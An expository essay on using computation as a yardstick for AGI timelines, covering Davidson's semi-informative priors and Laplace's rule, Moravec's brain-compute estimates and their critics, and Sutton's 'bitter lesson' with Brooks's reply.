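# Compute as a measure of progress toward AGI

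## How effort toward AGI is counted in trials

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field. Many forecasts of when they will succeed are based on what current systems can do, what they lack, and how fast the gap is closing. Another approach ignores these details and starts from how much effort has been made so far without producing AGI. That effort can be counted in years of work, researchers, or computation (compute), and the choice of unit can change the answer by a factor of three or more. The argument for counting compute is that it drives AI capability.

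The fullest version of the approach is in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and learns once a year how much effort went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. They hear nothing about chess programs, language models or any other intermediate progress. He asks what probability this person, having learned every year up to 2021 that no one has built AGI, should give to AGI by some later year. He mostly uses the end of 2036, so that readers can compare his answer with a forecast Open Philanthropy made in 2016 for the following twenty years.

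In this approach, each unit of effort counts as a trial that either produces AGI or fails to. We assume that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, p. Each failure is some evidence that p is small, and we can calculate how much with an old piece of mathematics.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the n days so far. He assumed that the sun rises each day with a fixed but unknown probability, and that before the first day every value of that probability between 0 and 1 is equally credible. The probability of another sunrise is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This rule of succession is easy to remember as the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days at the start, one with a sunrise and one without.

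Every trial so far has failed to produce AGI, so after n failed trials the probability that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each calendar year counts as one trial, the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 give a probability of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

Laplace's rule gives implausibly high probabilities for the first years of AI research. Before any trials have taken place, n is 0 and the rule gives a probability of one half. The scientists at Dartmouth should therefore have been 50% confident of AGI within a year and 91% confident of it within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast, which was knowable before any attempt at AGI had failed. The rule can't take this into account because it lowers the probability only in response to failed trials, so some of the early optimism remains in the 20% for 2036. The early predictions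 also depend on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length.

Laplace warned in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that counting cases assumes they are equally possible. Where they are not, we must first determine how possible each one is, which he called "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". Estimates of the probability of AGI depend mostly on this step.

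### A rule with a lower starting point

Davidson keeps Laplace's machinery and lets the starting point vary. Write the first-trial probability, the chance of success we assign to the first trial before seeing any failure, as 1/N. Let n be the number of failed trials and s the number of virtual successes, the imaginary successes we suppose ourselves to have seen beforehand. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then

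E(p) = 1/(N + n/s)

where E(p) stands for the expected value of the unknown p. The formula is again a fraction of observations. For s virtual successes to make up a share 1/N of the virtual observations, there must be Ns of those in all. Add n real failures and the successes make up s/(Ns + n) of the total, which is the same expression. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, s = 1.

The first-trial probability expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. The number of virtual successes determines how much failed trials lower that estimate. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compares two values using a starting estimate of 1/100. After 100 failed trials, the estimate falls to 1/200 with 1 virtual success, but only to 1/110 with 10. Davidson considers ther second change too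 small, since 100 straight failures should somewhat surprise a person who expected one success in a hundred. He rejects very small values because they make the estimate fall too much. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 unsurprising failures would cut it from 1/100 to 1/600. He favours values between 0.5 and 1, and usually uses 1.

A third input, the regime start-time, is the date (or level of effort) from which we start counting trials. Earlier failures are almost no evidence of how hard AGI is to build. For example, nobody built AGI in 1750, but that doesn't suggest it is hard to build with computers.

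With one virtual success the chance over several trials takes a simple form. Let b = N − 1, which is the number of virtual failures. If all earlier trials have failed, trial number j fails with probability (b + j − 1)/(b + j). To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply these fractions for trials n + 1 to n + m. Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, and what is left is (b + n)/(b + n + m). So

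chance of success in the next m trials = m/(b + n + m)

This fraction adds the real failures n to the virtual failures b. Before any effort, n is 0 and the chance of success within m trials reaches one half when m equals b, so b is the number of trials we would initially have thought gave even odds of success. If b is 1, as for Laplace, 64 years of failure far outweigh it. If b is in the hundreds, they make a modest difference, because a person who expected a long wait learns little from a wait of 64 years.

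Using shorter trials also makes no difference, provided that we choose the first-trial probability to suit their length. For example, a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years requires b = 180 with yearly trials and b = 2,160 with monthly trials. Switching from years to months multiplies b, n and m by twelve, so the fraction doesn't change.

### The forecast in calendar years

Davidson takes 1/300 as his central first-trial probability for a calendar year. Then b = 299, n = 64 for the years from 1956 to 2020, m = 16 for the years to 2036, and

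16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

If AGI has not been developed by the end of 2026, n rises to 70, m falls to 10, and the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 10/379, or 2.6%. The chance drops because fewer years are left, while the chance for any single coming year hardly changes.

The whole calculation depends on the 1/300 figure, and Davidson admits that the support for it is thin. He looks for classes of events that AGI might belong to, and considers the most relevant to be technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven such successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that the list leaves out, he gets a conservative 1/300, equivalent to a 25% chance within a century of effort. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a ceiling of about 1/130 a year. Notable mathematical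 conjectures are proved at a rate of about 1/170 a year, but proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. His preferred range, 1/1000 to 1/100, spans a factor of ten.

The table gives his results for the chance of AGI by 2036, with one virtual success and three start-times. He estimates that by 2000 a very large buyer could afford a computer comparable to the human brain. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

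| First-trial probability | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start-time matters most to optimists, because past failures count most against a high initial probability of success. Even the column for 1650 exaggerates the effect of an early start-time, since a year in the seventeenth century saw far less technical progress than a year in the twentieth. When Davidson weights years by technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years, and including it lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.1% at a first-trial probability of 1/300. Past failures alone therefore cannot justify a very low forecast. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought AGI extremely hard to begin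 with, or must have evidence that the isolated forecaster lacks.

An obvious objection is that research trials do not all have the same chance of success. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, because so much had to come first. Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own run of trials, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed. This shifts probability from the early years to later ones, so the forecast for 2036 rises to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The isolated forecaster does not know how many of the achievements have already been made. Davidson also tried assigning an initial 20% probability to AGI being impossible, which lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.2%. Both changes affect the forecast less than the choice of first-trial probability does.

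### Outside view and inside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between two ways of forecasting a project. Taking the inside view means working from the project's specifics, as when an engineer predicts how long a tunnel will take by adding up the stages of the dig. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of comparable projects, such as how long other tunnels took, and ignoring how this one works.

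Davidson means his forecast to be an outside view, in a slightly stretched sense. The isolated person may know that a serious field has been trying to build AGI since 1956, that science has a good record with ambitious goals, that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and how the inputs to AI research have grown. They may not know what AI systems can do, how those systems compare with brains, how much computation AGI might require, or when AI researchers expect it. Epoch AI contrasts this with the inside view taken by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation training a transformative AI system would take and when someone could afford it.

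This restriction makes the method ignore useful evidence. Nobody would use it to predict the release of the next iPhone if Apple had already announced the date, and where we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, extrapolating works better. Davidson thought in 2021 that his near-term probabilities were too high, because AI systems were plainly not close to AGI and his forecaster could not take that into account. The forecaster cannot take rapid progress into account either, so the resulting estimate is a starting point that other evidence may raise or lower.

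### Years, researcher-years and compute

Davidson considers three ways to define a trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system.

Compute here means a quantity of calculation. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds (about twelve days) performs 10^21 FLOP. Older writing on AI often gives speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a computer program.

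Davidson counts each 1% increase in effort as a trial because he does not know even roughly how much effort AGI will take; his uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. If every additional researcher-year were a trial of equal worth, a field growing exponentially would have most of its trials in its latest years, and the forecast would concentrate on one period without good reason. When trials are percentage increases, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts for as much as going from a million to two million. Each doubling is about 70 trials, and an input that grows at a constant percentage rate supplies the same number of trials every year.

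Overall research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson treats this as the growth rate implicit in the calendar-year estimate. For AI he uses 11%, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, a calendar year contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a typical year of research. Measured in typical years, the 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years to come become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, nearly double the calendar-year figure.

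Faster growth adds failures to the past as well as chances to the future. When b is as large as 299, the added chances outweigh the added failures, so the probability of AGI rises. The effect is greater when growth speeds up, because the coming years then contain more trials than the same number of past years did. Compute seemed to fit this pattern in 2021, since its price had been falling for decades and spending on the largest systems had recently risen sharply. Davidson's central estimate with compute trials is 15%, though a later start time accounts for part of the increase.

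Davidson gives the three units equal weight and arrives at about 8% overall. Using only one unit would give between roughly half that and nearly twice as much, depending on the unit. However, a forecaster who chooses compute must already believe that more computation is what brings AGI closer, which is a claim about how AI works and arguably an inside view. Davidson supposes that the claim is true, citing AI researchers who hold it, and works out what would follow.

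## Moravec's case that computing power paces AI

By the mid-1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing that computing power sets the pace of AI, a claim few of his colleagues accepted at the time. As a graduate student at Stanford, he wrote computer vision programs for the PDP-10, a mainframe that executed just under a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to an image of a million points. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times weaker than a human brain.

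Moravec estimated the gap between the human brain and the PDP-10 computer in two ways. The eye takes in about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and the visual cortex is thick enough for about a thousand layers of neurons that each apply one simple operation. Human vision can therefore perform about 10,000 operations a second on whole images, which is 1.6 million times the PDP-10's rate. For the whole brain, he multiplied 40 billion neurons by the thousand times a second each can switch on or off, and again put the ratio at about a million.

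Moravec compared AI with flight, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors struggled until they had engines with enough power for their weight. They then refined their aerodynamics using aeroplanes that already flew, though badly. Similarly, octopuses, birds and mammals evolved intelligence separately, which suggested to him that it need not be so hard to build. Researchers with weak computers had to search for methods that needed little computation, even though such methods might not exist. With more power, they could run methods that needed more computation and find out by experiment which ones worked.

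Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy computing power equivalent to a brain's. Prices fell much more slowly. In 1976 he priced the parts for a machine slightly weaker than 1 MIPS at $1,000, and by his later account, 1 MIPS in a personal computer still cost $1,000 in 1990.

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, sent him a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). McCarthy doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He also thought existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well, though he granted that the shortest path could include Moravec's millionfold increase.

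His sharpest point used Moravec's own arithmetic. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand visual operations to a large image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time. A weak computer slows a program but doesn't stop it from working, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly.

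Moravec's essay suggests one reason scarce compute would slow AI research even if the finished program could run on a modest machine. Researchers need computing power to discover a program as well as to run it. Nobody writes a working vision program at the first attempt, and a researcher who waits two days for each image can test fewer than 200 images a year.

### The retina as a yardstick

Moravec redid the comparison between brains and computers more carefully in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Both versions start from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood what the retina does, and roboticists had written programs that do much the same thing, so he could estimate how many computer instructions match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

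The human retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of a million fibres. Each fibre signals a difference in light at one patch of the image, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). The retina thus makes a million detections at once, and it repeats them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

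1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching all of it takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do what the brain does, which may be much less than the power needed to simulate its cells. His estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. That is probably too few to simulate a neuron, because a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of groups of about a thousand neurons.

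The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of the estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his forecasts, Moravec recalled that in 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper imply a lower figure than either, 1 million MIPS, because they give the brain 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina.

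The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned this extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which the journal published with Moravec's replies. He thought the retina was a poor guide to the rest of the brain because it is flat and highly optimised for one job, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to scale by number of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his numbers would make Moravec's figure too large, because the brain exceeds the retina by a smaller factor in neurons than in volume.

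Sandberg also made an independent estimate, supposing that the cortex has about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them, and that each link carries about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor way to measure useful computation, because the same number of signals can do very different amounts of work. He defended using volume as the measure, arguing that evolution can provide two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, and should therefore maximise computation per unit of volume. He conceded that the retina may be unrepresentative, either unusually dense in computation because vision is so important or unusually sparse because it has to be transparent.

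These methods give results from 10^6 to 10^10 MIPS. That range spans four orders of magnitude, or about thirteen doublings. Those doublings would take thirteen years at the yearly rate Moravec saw in the late 1990s and twenty-seven at the older rate of one every two years. Moravec's figure is in the middle of the range, and later work has not changed it much. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for a 2020 Open Philanthropy report and judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. That is ten times Moravec's figure if we treat an instruction as one FLOP.

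Sandberg also objected to MIPS as a unit. The count depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design, so it can mislead in comparisons of very different machines. Moravec answered that the standard benchmarks usually agreed within a factor of two. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain, but it matters more for the graphics processors of the 2020s, which are fast at some kinds of work and slow at others.

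### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, even though general computer power grew about a hundred-thousandfold, which seems to conflict with the idea that computing power drives AI. Moravec argued that AI researchers did not receive the increase. As the price of computing fell, spending per machine fell about as fast, and the savings went into more computers instead of more powerful ones. The table gives his account of the machines that AI researchers typically used.

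| Period | Typical machine | Approximate cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990 the price of a researcher's machine could hardly fall further, so its power rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Because of this history, a forecast that counts failed trials depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Counting calendar years gives thirty trials from 1960 to 1990. Counting 1% increases in the power available to a typical AI program gives almost none in those three decades and more than 600 in the next eight years.

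Shortage of money was the main reason for the stall, but Moravec also blamed a belief that 1 MIPS should be enough. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he traced this belief to arithmetic. The computers of the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks, so they seemed to have ample power. But people are slow at arithmetic because the brain did not evolve for it, and they use billions of neurons to process one digit a second. Computers seemed weak at vision, by contrast. A 1 MIPS computer took hours to do a serious analysis of one image, while a person does far more several times a second.

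Moravec's evidence that computing power paces AI comes mostly from machine vision. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line or spot in live video. At 10 MIPS, they could follow complex patches of grey. At 100 MIPS, they could follow roads, as the Navlab vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University showed on long drives. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough for finding objects in clutter, because programs could already do so in about an hour at 10 MIPS.

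Text and speech recognition followed a similar course. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared above 100 MIPS. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992 with about 115 MIPS, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. The programs' methods changed as computing power grew, but Moravec thought that this change itself depended on the added power. More powerful programs evaluate more hypotheses and have more parameters, which learning can adjust better than an overworked programmer can.

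Chess is Moravec's best comparison, because chess programmers had more powerful computers than robotics researchers did. From the 1960s onwards, computer companies seeking publicity lent chess programmers their largest machines. Between the 1950s and 1997, chess programs went from very weak play to beating the world champion, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew about ten-millionfold. For most of that period, robotics researchers worked with 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) and made little progress. The contrast suggests that computing power mattered, though chess also suits computers unusually well. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch noted in the peer commentary that chess needs relatively simple structures and heuristic search, while everyday thinking is far more complex.

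Moravec also used chess to check his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions on each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match that rate. This is one thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated for a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody has measured that efficiency, and Moravec could have explained a very different ratio just as easily, so the comparison gives little support to his estimate.

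### Hanson's objection about knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer or the largest one. His more serious objection was that Moravec's examples came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, where progress had followed computing power. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processing speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knows, and they attributed their slow progress to the enormous amount of knowledge someone would have to encode. Moravec's examples may therefore show only that computing power drives progress in fields where it is scarce.

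Moravec replied that these researchers had misjudged their own problems. They had tried to reproduce conscious thought, while most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson noticed the concession that knowledge was also needed and asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering it. Moravec answered only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a few researchers receiving 100 trillion operations per second overnight. Under the conditions of 1998, he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI".

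Moravec could have replied better with an example from his own paper. Sphinx II acquired its knowledge of speech by processing recordings, so for that kind of knowledge, computing power did part of the work that Hanson's researchers expected to do by hand. This method still requires recordings, and it is unclear how much knowledge a program can acquire this way. Hanson's objection was therefore stronger against the evidence Moravec had in 1998 than it would be against a general method of learning from large amounts of data.

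Moravec illustrated what he meant by a pacing factor with a simple model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs the same and provides 100 MIPS. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, so their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20, when human-level AI arrives. If their employer dismisses half of them and doubles the computing power of the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers left, it is ready in year 14.

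Moravec didn't think that ten researchers could make the necessary discoveries in time. He compared research to a lottery in which success depends on having enough tickets. In this model, AI can't arrive before the necessary computing power does, and it arrives later only if researchers' trial and error takes longer. Compute therefore limits progress as long as there are enough researchers to make the discoveries by the time the hardware is ready. Hanson pointed out that the model can't be checked without knowing how many trials AI requires, what each one costs, and how fast a given number of researchers can make them.

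### What Moravec predicted

Later writers disagree about what Moravec predicted. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines a conversation in which Moravec says that *Mind Children* projects "strong AI" for about 2010. Several readers objected that the book makes no such prediction, and Moravec's texts support their objection.

*Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. At the time, Moravec thought a humanlike machine would need that speed. The preface to his next book, *Robot* (1998), gives the earlier book's forecast for humanlike performance as forty years, or about 2028, on personal computers costing $10,000. A 1988 review in *Kirkus Reviews* quotes him as believing that robots with human intelligence would be common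 "within fifty years", or by 2038.

The hardware forecast implies AI in 2010 only if someone uses the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer to build one. Moravec had abandoned that assumption by the mid-1980s, according to his 2004 history. In the 1998 paper he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

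The 1998 paper predicts that the hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030. Moravec's dates for AI itself are less exact. The paper predicts that computers will overtake people in every human skill within about half a century, or by the late 2040s. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 *Scientific American* article, he gave 2040 for a mobile robot with human intellectual abilities. His earliest date from this period is in a reply to a commentator who wanted a crash programme, where he said he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". That remark is hard to reconcile with his other dates. Most of his forecasts from 1988 onwards fall between 2028 and the late 2040s.

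Yudkowsky's main criticism, which would apply whatever the date, is that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two. His retina calculation is an attempt to estimate the power needed, but it applies to programs about as efficient as the best vision software of the 1990s. Better methods might need less power, and a shortage of good ideas could delay AI after the hardware is ready.

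### The hardware forecast and the machines of the 2020s

Supercomputers reached the speeds Moravec forecast earlier than he predicted. Yudkowsky dates their reaching 10 trillion operations per second to 2008, but Moravec reported that several had passed that speed by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech passed it with 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million, well within the forecast in *Mind Children*. In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected supercomputers to exceed a higher target of 10^14 operations per second within a decade, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15.

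Moravec's 1998 forecast for cheap machines was also close, at least for raw arithmetic. He expected them to cost roughly $1,000 in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about 105 trillion FLOP/s. Its list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though the rest of the computer costs extra.

An ordinary processor with sixteen cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, provides about 320,000 MIPS, or one three-hundredth of the target. The graphics card is probably the fairer comparison for the retina calculation, because finding edges means repeating the same few steps at every point of an image, which graphics cards do well. The graphics card is a weaker comparison for tasks made up of long chains of different steps.

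Memory is much further behind. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, at about one byte each, hold 100 million megabytes. Computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and he expected that ratio to hold. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of what he thought a humanlike machine would need.

Moravec was also wrong about who would pay for large computers. He expected AI to wait for cheap machines because a supercomputer would yield only one artificial person. But he noted in the same paper that robots, unlike animals, can copy what another machine has learned, and he suggested that factories might train robot software on computers a thousand times more powerful than those inside the robots. An owner who can copy a trained program onto millions of machines has good reason to spend far more than $20 million training it. AI companies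 were doing so by the early 2020s, before a $1,000 computer had reached Moravec's target.

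## Sutton's bitter lesson

Moravec thought more computing power would let researchers find the methods they lacked. Richard Sutton later argued for a particular kind of method. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin".

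### The argument

The price of computation falls exponentially, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed. With fixed computing power, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem, and this works quickly. But if computing power doubles every eighteen months, it rises fourfold during a three-year project and a hundredfold in a decade. A program that can use the extra computation then overtakes one that can't.

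Sutton names two kinds of method that can keep using more computation. They are search, which tries many possibilities and compares the results, and learning, which adjusts a program in response to examples or experience. Hand-built knowledge can't grow just by using more computation, because somebody has to add each piece, and the additions make a program more complicated and harder to combine with search or learning. Sutton also thinks people would never finish adding knowledge, because the world is too complex to write down.

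Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says that in practice they do, because time spent on one is time lost to the other and researchers grow attached to their own ideas. His argument therefore depends on historical evidence, and he offers four cases.

### Chess and Go

A classic chess program examines each legal move, each reply to it, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores each final position, and the program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player picks their best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one half-move (a move by one player) deeper multiplies the number of positions by about 35. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips sequences that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best, this reduces the factor to the square root of 35, or about 6, so a machine six times as fast can search one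 half-move deeper in the same time.

Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, ran this search on 480 purpose-built chess chips. Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess were dismayed when a simpler approach won. But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function scored about 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king, and its designers set many of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters. They also gave it a library of openings. So chess is good evidence that search is valuable, but weaker evidence that human knowledge was a hindrance.

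Go is a clearer example, because it has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, learned its own evaluation function. It started from the rules and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero plays against itself, searching ahead before each move and using the network to choose which sequences to examine. Afterwards it adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to those the search produced and the estimates come closer to the games' results. The better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

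AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, began by learning from records of human games. Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge.

The two chess machines also used computation differently. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's maximum of 200 million, and played far better. It did more computation on each position and had used an enormous amount in training. Ranking the machines by positions searched would therefore put AlphaZero behind Deep Blue, and counting only training compute would leave out almost all of the computation Deep Blue used.

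### Speech and vision

In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, roughly the sounds a speaker intends. Each state produces measurable sounds with certain probabilities. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then finds the sequence of states most likely to have produced a new recording. By Sutton's account, the statistical methods won and took over all of natural language processing in the following decades. Anna Rogers (2026), who works in that field, quotes a joke by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

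Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or distinctive points that researchers had defined by hand. Neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced them. The turning point was AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) quotes the prediction by AlexNet's creators that their results would improve if they simply waited for "faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics processors). Speech and vision systems needed more data as well as more computation, so these cases can't show which of the two mattered more. Chess and Go programs can generate their own data by playing.

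### Three claims about computation

People cite the essay for three different claims:

- AI needs cheap computation in order to progress.
- As computation gets cheaper, general methods beat hand-built knowledge.
- The amount of computation measures how far AI has come.

Sutton assumes that cheap computation is necessary and argues that general methods outperform their rivals. His cases compare competing methods in the same field as computers improve. They indicate which method will be ahead once computation is plentiful, but not how much that method improves with each increase. General methods would still be ahead whether a tenfold increase in compute improved them greatly or only slightly.

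Using compute as a unit requires the claim about measurement. Davidson counts all compute trials equally, however well developers use the added compute. In Sutton's account of speech recognition, progress came when computation was available and "a means was found to put it to good use". If developers find the means late, compute can grow for years without bringing AGI much closer, and Davidson's method would still count hundreds of failed trials in those years.

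Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, gives examples of both kinds of shortage. He once had hopes for programs that search automatically for better network designs, but now thinks they wasted compute that would have been better used on a larger standard model. He also found old papers with the right ideas whose authors had too little data and compute to make them work. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) likewise accepts that scale is necessary, but argues that it is not enough to explain recent progress.

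### Brooks on human design

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out how much human design remained in the winning systems. The image networks of the time were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every point of a picture, so a network that can recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. People built in this ability, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it would require several orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, decide how to train it and label the pictures.

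Brooks's best example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one network classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to work out an object's real colour from the light reaching a camera. Developers could add training pictures until it learned to do this, but he called that "sleight of hand", since people would still be supplying the knowledge through labels.

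Sutton's essay already lists convolution among the few things built into modern vision networks. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said more bluntly, "You need fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. Sutton didn't believe that computation makes human design unnecessary, which is the idea Brooks's examples refute. The examples do expose a vagueness in the essay, because convolution is both knowledge about images and a way of using computation.

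Later work on convolution supports Sutton's argument. In 2020 Google researchers tested the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million. As Sutton's argument predicts, the built-in knowledge stopped helping as training grew, though the vision transformer needed far more data to catch up.

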